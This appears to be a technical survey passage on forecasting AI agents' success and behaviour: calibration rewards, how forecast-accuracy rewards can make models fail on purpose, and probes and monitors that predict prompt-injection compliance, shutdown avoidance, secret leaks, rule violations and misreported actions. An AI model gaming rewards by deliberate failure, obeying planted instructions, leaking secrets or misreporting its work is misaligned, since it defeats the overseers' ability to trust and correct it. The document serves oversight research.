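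A formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output had AUROCs of 0.787 in ALFWorld and 0.855 in TextWorld, better than the trained forecasts. In WebShop its AUROC was 0.799, below the trained forecasts. After Hathidara statistically removed the influence of these two quantities, the trained forecasts still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained ones were close to chance. The recordings contain only one run per game, so task difficulty could explain all of the remaining predictive power.

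The other baseline is token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. It outperformed the untrained agent's stated forecasts, but after training on the recorded runs, the agent's forecasts outperformed it in all three environments.

| Environment | Entropy, before training | Entropy, after training | Stated forecast, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.741 | 0.660 | 0.689 |
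| TextWorld | 0.667 | 0.399 | 0.722 |
| WebShop | 0.806 | 0.430 | 0.850 |

The figures are AUROCs for predicting success from lower entropy. In TextWorld and WebShop, they fell below 0.5, so the trained agent's entropy tended to be lower on steps from failed runs than on steps from successful ones. In ALFWorld, entropy kept some of its predictive power.

The likely cause is that the agent became more certain about nearly everything. In ALFWorld, its average entropy fell from 0.145 to 0.025, which leaves much less variation for a monitor to use. Half of the reward in this version of the training was for repeating the recorded action. That makes an agent more certain whether or not its actions are good, and most of the recorded runs were failures.

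The training did not target entropy. An overseer who tested an entropy monitor on the original WebShop agent would have measured an AUROC of 0.806, but after the update the same monitor would have done slightly worse than picking steps at random. Hathidara did not measure entropy for the agents trained in live environments, so it is unclear how much the monitor degrades when an agent learns from its own runs.

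## Rewarding accurate forecasts, and when that rewards failing on purpose

Training on outcomes can make an agent's forecasts more accurate, but the agent's own actions help determine those outcomes. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts can increase its reward by predicting better or by making the result easier to predict, and failure is the easiest result to bring about. The coding agent could submit an empty patch, forecast a 0% chance of success and get a perfect Brier score. Whether training teaches the agent to fail on purpose depends on the size of the reward for success relative to the penalty for an inaccurate forecast.

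### Certain failure is easy to forecast

A forecaster who honestly reports a success probability of $p$ expects a Brier penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. An agent forecasting its own success can reduce this penalty by changing $p$, which an outside observer can't do. The agent often can't raise $p$ to 1, but it can nearly always lower it to 0 by failing on purpose.

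In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone, which rewarded accurate forecasts but not correct answers. Its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned it a perfect 0.00 for both Brier score and calibration error. An overseer looking only at those scores would have concluded that the forecast channel was flawless.

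In a variant, the researchers applied the training signal only to the text after the answer, where the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence. This prevented the collapse, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%. Calibration error was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, meaning the forecasts hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The problem is older than language models. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013), a paper on auctions, mentions earlier work on forecasters who take undesirable actions to make their predictions come true, and on "principal-aligned" scoring rules that encourage beneficial actions instead. A related problem arises when people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.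 Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the best-scoring report generally differs from what the expert believes. An overseer who stops runs with low forecasts creates this second problem, but an agent can fail on purpose even if nobody reads its forecast.

### RLCR pays for success as well

The method that Damani and colleagues propose is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). For a forecast $f$ and an outcome $y$, the reward is

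$$R = y - (f - y)^2.$$

A correct answer earns $1 - (1-f)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-f^2$. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (f-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best forecast is therefore $f = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Certain failure with a forecast of 0 earns nothing, while an honest attempt with any chance of success has a positive expected reward, such as 0.09 when the chance is 30%.

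But the incentive is weak on hard tasks. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 if the reward is for correctness alone. Even a small penalty per step can outweigh it. Suppose the agent also loses 0.005 per step, as in the coding example, and a real attempt takes 40 steps. At a 30% chance of success, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.09 − 0.20 = −0.11, while giving up on the first step loses only 0.005. Without the Brier penalty, the attempt's expected reward would be 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10. In this example, adding the Brier penalty raises the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile from about 20% to about 44%.

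### How heavy the forecast penalty can be

Now let the developer multiply the Brier penalty by a weight $w$. An honest agent expects

$$p - w\,p(1-p) = p\,\bigl[1 - w(1-p)\bigr],$$

which is negative when $p < 1 - 1/w$. Below that point, the agent earns more by failing for certain. With $w = 2$, the break-even chance is 50%. An agent with a 30% chance expects $0.3 - 2 \times 0.21 = -0.12$ if it tries and 0 if it gives up. With $w$ at 1 or below, trying is never worse than giving up, so RLCR uses the largest safe weight.

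The logarithmic score has no safe weight. With a bonus of 1 for success, an honest agent expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative for every $p$ below about 0.65. A larger bonus lowers the break-even point but never removes it, because the penalty for succeeding after a forecast near 0 has no upper limit.

| Chance of success | Correctness only | Brier, $w = 1$ | Brier, $w = 2$ | Logarithmic score |
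|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. Deliberate failure earns 0 in every column.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call deliberate failure of this kind confidence reward hacking. They derive a general test that also covers rewards in which the bonus for success depends on the stated confidence. Let $R_1(f)$ be the reward for a success and $R_0(f)$ the reward for a failure. Suppose honest forecasts are optimal, higher confidence never lowers the reward for a success, and it never raises the reward for a failure. Then the agent never gains by lowering its chance of success,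 provided that

$$R_1(0) \ge R_0(0).$$

To avoid rewarding deliberate failure, the reward for a success that the agent gave almost no chance must be at least as large as the reward for a failure that it fully expected. An honest agent's expected reward rises with $p$ at the rate $R_1(p) - R_0(p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0$, so it is enough to check there. At that point, the weighted Brier penalty gives a reward of $1 - w$ for success and 0 for failure, so it meets the condition when $w \le 1$. The logarithmic score gives minus infinity for success, so it fails the condition.

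The test also suggests fixing the logarithmic score by preventing the agent from stating a confidence below about 0.5%. This bounds the penalty, and Tan and colleagues calculate that a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, is then safe.

RLCR only just passes this test, because its lowest reward for a correct answer and its highest reward for a wrong one are both 0. Xuan and colleagues point out that this tie may make learning sensitive to the training data. Their alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. Adding 1 to RLCR's reward whenever the model succeeds would have a similar effect. The expected reward becomes $p + p^2$, so a 10% chance of success gives an expected reward of 0.11 instead of 0.01. Apart from the overall scale, this is the same as halving the weight on the Brier penalty.

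### Models that learned to give up

Damani and colleagues compared the two scores on an artificial task. A hidden process repeatedly draws one of five options, each with its own fixed probability. The model sees between zero and five past draws and must predict the next one. It may also answer −1, which is never correct, with a confidence of 0. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 such problems, once with each score.

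With the logarithmic score, the model soon began answering −1 to nearly every problem. Its accuracy was 0%, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.00. With the Brier penalty, the model kept predicting real options and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. Both results match the calculation, since 34.4% is far below the logarithmic score's break-even of 65%. But the prompt described the −1 option, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would discover deliberate failure by itself.

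The logarithmic score caused no such collapse on HotpotQA. The model trained with it answered 59.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier score. But every test question came with both paragraphs needed to answer it, while two thirds of the training questions lacked one or both, so a model that had learned to give up only when evidence was missing could still have done well on this test.

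Tan and colleagues separated questions by difficulty to check whether the model gave up selectively. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a similar version of HotpotQA, in which the harder questions were missing relevant sources. The table gives the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, $w = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
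| Brier, $w = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With $w = 2$, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. In some responses it wrote only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns more reward, so this can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. An average over all questions would hide much of the pattern, so an overseer should compare the model's accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained without the forecast reward.

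The break-even point does not predict exactly when this will happen. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the model trained with $w = 2$ lost less than half a percentage point even on hard problems, although it solved only about a third of them. Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference. One factor may be that expected reward under $w = 2$ falls as $p$ rises to 0.25 and increases after that. Gradual training could therefore push a model with a 20% chance of success towards failure and one with a 40% chance towards success, even though the second model would earn more by always failing.

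Safe rewards can also make models give up more often. Qwen3-4B declined to answer 6% of the hard questions after training for correctness alone and 53% with $w = 2$. With $w = 1$, it declined 25%, and its accuracy on hard questions was 18.9% instead of 21.3%. A small Gemma 4 model declined only 3% under the same reward, so the effect varies between models. The increase in declined questions fits the weak incentive to attempt hard ones, since an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025 under RLCR.

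Another reward that passes the test, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, gives about half as much reward as RLCR when the chance of success is low. On the easier DeepMath problems, it reduced accuracy from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues suggest that training initially favours low-confidence responses, which are less often correct, so the model has fewer successes to learn from. If a reward passes the test, the best policy is to try, but training may find that policy slowly or never.

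### What RLCR gained over separate classifiers

In RLCR's main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B model on HotpotQA and another on mathematics. Each model reasons, answers, analyses what could be wrong with the answer, and then writes its confidence. For comparison, they also trained models for correctness alone and used several other methods to predict those models' success. They trained classifiers as large as the model itself to read the question and the whole solution, using either the logarithmic or the squared-error loss. They also fitted a linear probe to the model's final-layer hidden state.

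Each cell below gives AUROC and then calibration error. "Other sets" are subjects absent from the reinforcement learning.

| Source of forecast | HotpotQA | Other sets | Mathematics | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, correctness-only training | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
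| Classifier, squared-error loss | 0.65 / 0.09 | 0.60 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.30 |
| Written, RLCR | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

Adding forecasts had little effect on accuracy. Models trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, against 63.0% for correctness-only training, and 72.7% of the mathematics problems, against 72.9%. On the other datasets, RLCR was 2.3 points more accurate than correctness-only training when both were trained on HotpotQA, and 1.6 points less accurate when both were trained on mathematics.

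On familiar subjects, RLCR has no clear advantage over a separate classifier. It was slightly better on HotpotQA, but its AUROC on mathematics was much lower. Much of the fall in calibration error on HotpotQA comes from learning the base rate. RLCR's Brier score there was 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.235 for always forecasting the base rate of 62.1% and 0.24 for the probe.

The main evidence for RLCR comes from unfamiliar subjects, where its AUROC was higher than that of every classifier and probe. Its calibration error of 0.21 to 0.25 is still too large for an overseer to take its stated probabilities literally. Damani and colleagues suggest that written reasoning about uncertainty, the changing difficulty of the forecasting task during training, and the use of one network for answers and forecasts might all help RLCR on unfamiliar subjects. When they removed the written analysis,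 RLCR's calibration error on these subjects rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the same analysis to the correctness-only model reduced its error only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward contributed much more than the extra reasoning.

These AUROCs pool different questions, so they may mostly measure how well the forecasts separate easy questions from hard ones. Some evidence suggests that the forecasts also distinguish between answers to the same question. When the researchers sampled several answers to each question and chose one by vote, weighting the votes by stated confidence gave higher accuracy than counting them equally. The two methods would have chosen the same answers if the model had given every answer to a question the same confidence.

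Accuracy can fall under a forecast reward without the model failing on purpose. One version of the mathematics model first learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. Its AUROC rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told it not to put in arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%. This suggests a formatting habit from mathematics training.

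### Feeding the surprise back into training

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, use forecasts without rewarding their accuracy. After the agent has acted, but before the result is known, the same model answers a separate question: will this succeed, will it fail, or is it unsure? The surprise $\xi$ is 1 if the model predicted success and failed, or predicted failure and succeeded. Otherwise it is 0. The method then multiplies the ordinary training loss for that attempt by

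$$1 + \alpha\xi,$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1, so the model learns twice as much from results that it got wrong. For conversations with several turns, the surprise can also take values between 0 and 1. The training treats $\xi$ as a fixed number and sends no learning signal through the prediction.

To see what this rewards, suppose that ordinary training gives a success an advantage of +1 and a failure −1. With $\alpha = 1$, these become:

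| | Model predicted success | Model predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | +1 | +2 |
| Attempt fails | −2 | −1 |

Success scores higher than failure whatever the model predicted, so the method doesn't reward deliberate failure. But for a given outcome, predicting failure always gives the higher score. If training could change the predictions directly, the best policy would be to try hard and always predict failure. Blocking the prediction's learning signal prevents that direct change. Training could still push predictions toward failure indirectly, because the same weights produce actions and predictions, and because the predictor reads the agent's response. Among correct responses, training more strongly reinforces those that the predictor rated less likely to succeed.

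Something like this happened when Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO in tutoring conversations. With $\alpha = 2$, its predictions collapsed towards a constant forecast of failure. Only 2.5% of its predicted successes failed, the lowest share of the GRPO runs, and 84.0% of all its predictions were correct, against 83.5% without the method. An overseer would not have noticed the collapse from either figure. The method worked better with $\alpha = 1$. The agent's predictions were correct 87.8% of the time, and its average score rose by 7.2 points. The experiment doesn't establish that the uneven incentive caused the collapse.

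The results on single-answer tasks are also mixed. These experiments used a different base method, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. On science questions, 34.2% of predicted successes failed after ordinary training, compared with 23.9% after surprise weighting with $\alpha = 1$. But giving extra weight to all failures, without using the forecasts, lowered the share almost as much, to 25.0%. Average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.0% with surprise weighting at $\alpha = 1$, and to 65.4% with extra weight on random attempts. The forecasts made a clearer difference on tool use, where 33.6% of predicted successes failed with surprise weighting and 39.3% failed with extra weight on failures.

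Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical motivation for why predictions should improve, but say it is not a guarantee. Their argument includes the effect of each update on how often surprises occur, while the implemented update omits this effect because it treats the surprise as fixed. They also acknowledge that an agent might learn to look well calibrated by avoiding difficult but necessary tasks, and they rely on the reward for task success to prevent this.

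### Longer tasks and easier subgoals

RLCR's theorem applies to choosing among possible answers to one fixed question. An agent on a long task may forecast at every step, choose between approaches, and decide what to attempt next. Part of the theorem's guarantee still holds in this setting.

Let $p_0$ be the chance of success at the start and $p_t$ the honest forecast after step $t$. The later forecasts average out to $p_0$, and as the run provides more information, they tend to move towards 0 or 1. The average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ therefore never exceeds $p_0(1-p_0)$. If the weights on all the forecast penalties add up to $W$, the expected reward for an honest attempt is at least

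$$p_0 - W p_0(1-p_0).$$

With $W$ at 1 or below, trying is never worse than certain failure, but the developer must limit the total weight across all forecasts. Suppose a 40-step run has a full Brier penalty at every step and one bonus of 1 for success. If the chance of success stays at 90% until the end, an agent that tries expects $0.9 - 40 \times 0.09 = -2.7$, while certain failure, correctly forecast, scores 0. Trying is better only if the chance of success is above 97.5%. Honest forecasts remain optimal throughout because each one is still properly scored. Hathidara credited each step only with the score of its own forecast, and the agents' task success held steady.

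The other part of the guarantee, that a higher chance of success always earns more, does not carry over. Suppose the coding agent can choose between two approaches and forecasts once, just before it submits. A thorough repair succeeds 60% of the time, but the agent can't tell whether it worked. A quick patch succeeds 45% of the time, and a local test reveals the result. Under RLCR, the repair earns $0.6^2 = 0.36$ on average. Because the agent knows whether the patch worked when it forecasts, the patch earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or 0.45 on average. Training would favour the patch, although it fails more often.

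In general, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t^2] = p_0^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p_t),$$

so the agent earns more if it knows more by the time it forecasts. This can be useful, since it encourages the agent to test its work. It becomes harmful when the most predictable approach isn't the most successful one.

A smaller weight $W$ on the forecast reward limits the incentive to fail on purpose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers a forecaster whose predictions determine which action someone else takes. If any two actions differ in expected value by at least $\Delta$, a scoring rule smaller than $\Delta$ can't make the worse action more attractive. The same condition applies here, but real agents have many approaches that differ only slightly, so there may be no useful minimum gap. Even without one, an honest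 forecaster's expected Brier penalty is at most $W/4$, so the forecast reward can never justify giving up more than $W/4$ in probability of success. That limit is 25 percentage points at $W = 1$ and 2.5 points at $W = 0.1$. A smaller weight also weakens the incentive to forecast accurately.

None of these limits applies if the agent can choose what counts as success. Suppose it sets its own subgoals and receives RLCR's reward for each. Listing the files in a directory is certain to succeed and earns 1, while a real repair with a 50% chance of success earns 0.25 on average. A reward for correctness alone would also favour the easy subgoal, but by 0.5 instead of 0.75. The developer can prevent this by defining success before the run starts and scoring every forecast against the original task.

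There is little direct evidence about which of these problems occur in practice. RLCR's experiments all concern single answers. Conversations in *Prospective Hindsight* had at most 48 turns, and a language model judged each turn separately, so the agent never had to wait until the end of a long task to learn whether it had succeeded.

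## Reading upcoming behaviour from internal states

An agent already outputs its next action, so a head that predicts only that action gives an overseer no new information. A prediction is useful if it covers several steps, such as whether a coding agent will edit the test file within the next ten, or if it estimates the probability of a behaviour before the text shows any sign of it. Agents that reason before acting offer more opportunity for such predictions, because they may write hundreds of tokens between reading something and responding to it.

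### The baseline: run the agent forward and count

An overseer can estimate these odds without a probe by copying the agent and its environment, running the copy for ten steps several times, and counting the runs in which it edits the test file. If the true chance is $p$, the estimate from $K$ reruns is typically off by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, or 13 percentage points for a 20% chance and ten reruns. Rare behaviours need hundreds of reruns, and even ten reruns at every step of a 40-step run would take about 4,000 extra agent steps.

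The expected Brier score of the rerun estimate is $p(1-p)(1 + 1/K)$, so a probe with forecast $f$ does better whenever

$$(f-p)^2 < \frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

A probe that misses the true probability of a behaviour by 15 percentage points is about as accurate as 11 reruns of the agent if that probability is 50%, but only as accurate as 4 reruns if it is 10%.

Reruns also show how much of the outcome any probe could predict. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that encounter a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has planted in an email, document or other tool output. The agents worked on simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The researchers replayed each run up to the step where the agent first read the injection, then reran the rest four or eight times.

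For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variation in whether the agent obeyed, and reruns from the same point accounted for the other 9%. With reasoning on, the starting points' share fell to 62%. A probe that reads the model at the starting point can explain at most this share, because the rest is not yet determined. The outcome became more settled as the agent reasoned. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning determined 36% of the remaining variation, and the first 70% determined 62% of it.

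Jia and colleagues also built a monitor from reruns. It continues a partly written piece of reasoning four times and uses GPT-5 to judge whether the resulting tool calls follow a planted instruction. Among runs from the same starting point, its AUROC was within 0.04 of their estimate of the best possible. The gap is small partly because they estimated that limit from the same four continuations. Still, the result shows that GPT-5 can recognise calls that follow the instruction, which GPT-4o often could not. The monitor needs a sandboxed copy of the environment if the behaviour may take several turns to appear.

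### States, labels, lookahead and loss

A developer can build a predictor that takes less compute by fitting a probe in the same way as for predicting success, but pairing each hidden state with later behaviour instead of the run's outcome. The simplest choice is the hidden state at the last token before the model starts to write. The probe can also use the state at the end of each sentence of reasoning, or a summary of the states at all the tokens so far. Most of the studies below use a layer near the middle of the network or somewhat later.

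For a lookahead of $k$ steps, the label is 1 if the behaviour occurs between steps $t+1$ and $t+k$, and 0 otherwise. The developer can take it from the recorded run or rerun the agent from step $t$ and use the share of reruns that show the behaviour. If $q$ is the label and $h_t$ the hidden state, a linear probe outputs $f = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and training minimises

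$$-q\ln f - (1-q)\ln(1-f).$$

This is the logarithmic score, extended to labels between 0 and 1. Labels from a single run are noisier than labels averaged over reruns, so the probe needs more examples.

A longer lookahead gives the overseer more time to respond, but the prediction is harder and takes longer to check. The developer can train a probe for each of several lookaheads on the same states and compare them, which takes little extra work once the states have been recorded.

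### Future tokens are harder to predict than kinds of behaviour

Multi-token prediction is a related design that developers use to improve a model's performance or speed. The model gets several output layers, and the $k$-th learns to predict the token $k$ places ahead:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln P_k(x_{t+k} \mid h_t).$$

The text provides the labels, so nobody has to define or detect a behaviour. But a single shell command can easily be 20 tokens long, so a model with four such layers doesn't predict beyond the current action. Each layer also gives a separate distribution for one position, without indicating which tokens belong together. An overseer would have to add up the probabilities of every possible command that edits the test file.

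Using probes to look further ahead doesn't seem promising either. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models continue ordinary passages and trained linear probes to predict later tokens. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. They trained the probes on only 1,000 passages, so more data might have revealed a weak signal.

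The same kind of probe worked much better on rhyming couplets. At the line break, it could often predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line, about eight tokens later on average. The rhyme allows fewer words in that position than ordinary text would. A monitor should therefore try to predict broad categories of behaviour that the situation already constrains, such as whether the agent will edit a test. It probably can't predict the exact command the agent will run ten steps later.

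A state can predict a behaviour without causing it. Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break of a couplet with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then followed the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost never changed their rhyme, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break. These models were still using the last word of the first line. A monitor can use such a signal, but there is less reason to expect the signal to last if the agent changes.

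### Predicting a whole answer from the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested whether a model's response is predictable before it writes anything. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning and then answer. They used linear probes on layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, to predict properties of the complete response.

Each probe abstained when its confidence was below a threshold. The researchers used a validation set to find the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were correct. On 27 text-classification datasets, they used the probe's prediction as the answer unless it abstained, in which case they let the model write its explanation. This reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%.

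The probes could also predict whether the model would decline. They made confident predictions on 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, but on only 15% and 44% of two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. These predictions were right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy fell as low as 84% when the probes predicted whether the model would produce correctly formatted JSON, so they did not always meet the 90% target on new data.

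Prediction accuracy fell as outputs got longer. The correlation was only about −0.06, but the outputs were short explanations, far shorter than an agent's run.

Probes predicted whether the model would give a wrong answer at close to chance accuracy. Ashok and May suggest this is because a probe can use only knowledge the model already encodes. Predicting behaviour is therefore different from predicting success, which is the task of the probes and value heads described earlier. Accuracy improved with model size between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

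### Following the odds through a chain of reasoning

A prediction made from the prompt alone is the same for every attempt at that prompt. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues studied how the likelihood of each behaviour changes while a model reasons in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026). They tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on six behaviours. Three were multiple-choice preferences for taking a smaller reward sooner, avoiding shutdown, and seeking wealth. The others were complying with harmful requests, following injected instructions, and siding with users who were in the wrong.

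In each dataset, between 23% and 88% of prompts led the same model to behave differently across ten responses. To label the reasoning, the researchers cut each response after every sentence, had the model complete it ten times from there, and recorded how often the behaviour appeared. If responses average 50 sentences, labelling ten responses to each of 100 training prompts takes 500,000 completions. They then trained linear probes to predict these rates from the hidden state at the end of each sentence.

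The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not for 64% to 91% of the states, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. The average error in their predicted probabilities was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice preferences and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for the other behaviours. Some of this error comes from the labels, which are estimates from ten completions each. If the true chance is 50%, even a perfect forecast will differ from such an estimate by 0.12 on average.

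These scores pool different prompts, so the probes could achieve some of their accuracy by detecting prompts that usually lead to the behaviour. But a further experiment suggests that they also distinguish between responses to the same prompt. The researchers generated several candidates for each sentence of the response and kept the one that a slightly more complex probe scored highest or lowest. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally complied with 70% of the harmful requests. Always choosing the lowest-scoring sentence reduced this to 29%, and always choosing the highest-scoring one raised it to 90%. Choosing between sentences would not have had this effect if the probe had detected only differences between prompts.

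Kortukov and colleagues also trained some probes on the final answers alone, where the behaviour is already visible. These probes predicted the behaviour much less accurately from the earlier reasoning. A developer who wants early warnings should therefore train probes on states from before the behaviour, rather than reuse a probe built to detect it in finished text.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) took a probe reading at every token and treated the sequence of readings as a signal over time. They tested whether this signal could predict harmful responses and wrong mathematics answers in seven reasoning models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families.

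Readings from single tokens changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The researchers got a steadier signal by keeping the highest value so far for each number in the probe's internal summary of the text. For harmful responses, this raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.93. Averaging over tokens instead gave 0.91. Language models that read the written reasoning scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

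The shape of the signal contained some extra information, which a second classifier extracted using features such as trend and volatility. These features helped most when the original probe was poor, for example on a dataset unlike its training data, and they always improved performance when the probe's AUROC was below 0.70. They added little when the probe already worked well.

Harmful responses usually follow harmful requests, so a probe could do well on this test mainly by judging the request. Responses that were harmful despite harmless-looking reasoning are a harder test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, both the basic probe and the classifier that used the signal's shape caught only about 40% of them.

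### Forecasting reruns and changed inputs

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) presents a forecaster that predicts how a model would behave in other runs. It takes one complete response and predicts either how often the model would give the same answer again or how much that answer would change if a given part of the prompt were removed. Someone reviewing an agent could use the first prediction to judge whether a result was typical, and the second to check whether an action depended on one suspicious sentence in the prompt.

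The labels came from running the model ten times on each prompt and, for the second question, ten times on each shortened version. The forecaster starts as a copy of the model with a new prediction head, and training adjusts the whole copy. The main tests used OLMo-3-7B-Think on logic puzzles, mathematical word problems and factual claims. The table gives the rank correlation between forecasts and measured behaviour, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

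| Forecaster | Effect of removing input | Same answer on rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Fine-tuned copy, without the written reasoning | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Same network, trained from random weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Head on the frozen model | 0.245 | 0.475 |

A head on the frozen model did much worse than the fine-tuned copy, especially on changed inputs. The best version is therefore a separate predictor that reads the agent's text without access to the acting network's activations. Levy and colleagues write that the reasoning matters for both questions, but their results support this mainly for reruns, because removing the reasoning barely affected the forecasts for changed inputs.

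The forecaster also beat much larger models that had no training on the target model's behaviour. For Qwen3.5-2B, its rerun forecasts had a correlation of 0.740, compared with 0.224 for GPT-5.4 and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.6. It used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. It did not transfer well without more training. On a dataset it had not been trained on, the correlation for OLMo's reruns was between 0.005 and 0.242, and rose to between 0.193 and 0.539 after up to about 600 further training steps.

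### Tests on tool-using agents

Few experiments test these methods on agents that take several actions, and most of those concern attacks or broken rules. Several others predict only the agent's next step. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict whether a model is about to call a tool. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), hidden states indicate whether a tool is needed, even when the agent fails to use one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) adds a probe that predicts whether the next action is low, medium or high risk.

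In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured how prediction accuracy changes with distance from the predicted behaviour. An operator told an agent to keep a value such as an access token secret, and a second agent asked for it for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in. Before each model call, a linear probe read the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Raghav compared only calls from the same scenario and round, so the probe could not score well by learning that leaks tend to come early.

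| Prediction (AUROC) | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will leak the secret at some point | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| It will leak in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| It will leak in the next call | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| It will leak in this call | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The same, from a classifier trained on the text | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The probe was accurate just before the leak but much less accurate one call earlier. Even at its best, it was only slightly better than a simple word-based classifier trained on the same calls. It also flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rules allowed the disclosure. The probe therefore seems to predict disclosure in general rather than forbidden disclosure specifically.

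*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open-weight agents. Each task had two versions, identical except for one fact that determined whether an action was authorised. Right after the agent read this fact, a probe predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.58, slightly better than a trained text classifier (0.55) and a language model reading the agent's reasoning (also 0.55). Just before the tool call, the three scored 0.94, 0.93 and 0.94. Two actions before the violation, the text classifier was slightly ahead.

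Hidden states had a clearer advantage when the agent was told to leave permissions out of its reasoning. In this setting, Fayyazi and colleagues predicted whether the agent's final report would misrepresent what it had done. The probe scored 0.81 and the language model reading the reasoning scored 0.65, but the trained text classifier came close to the probe at 0.78.

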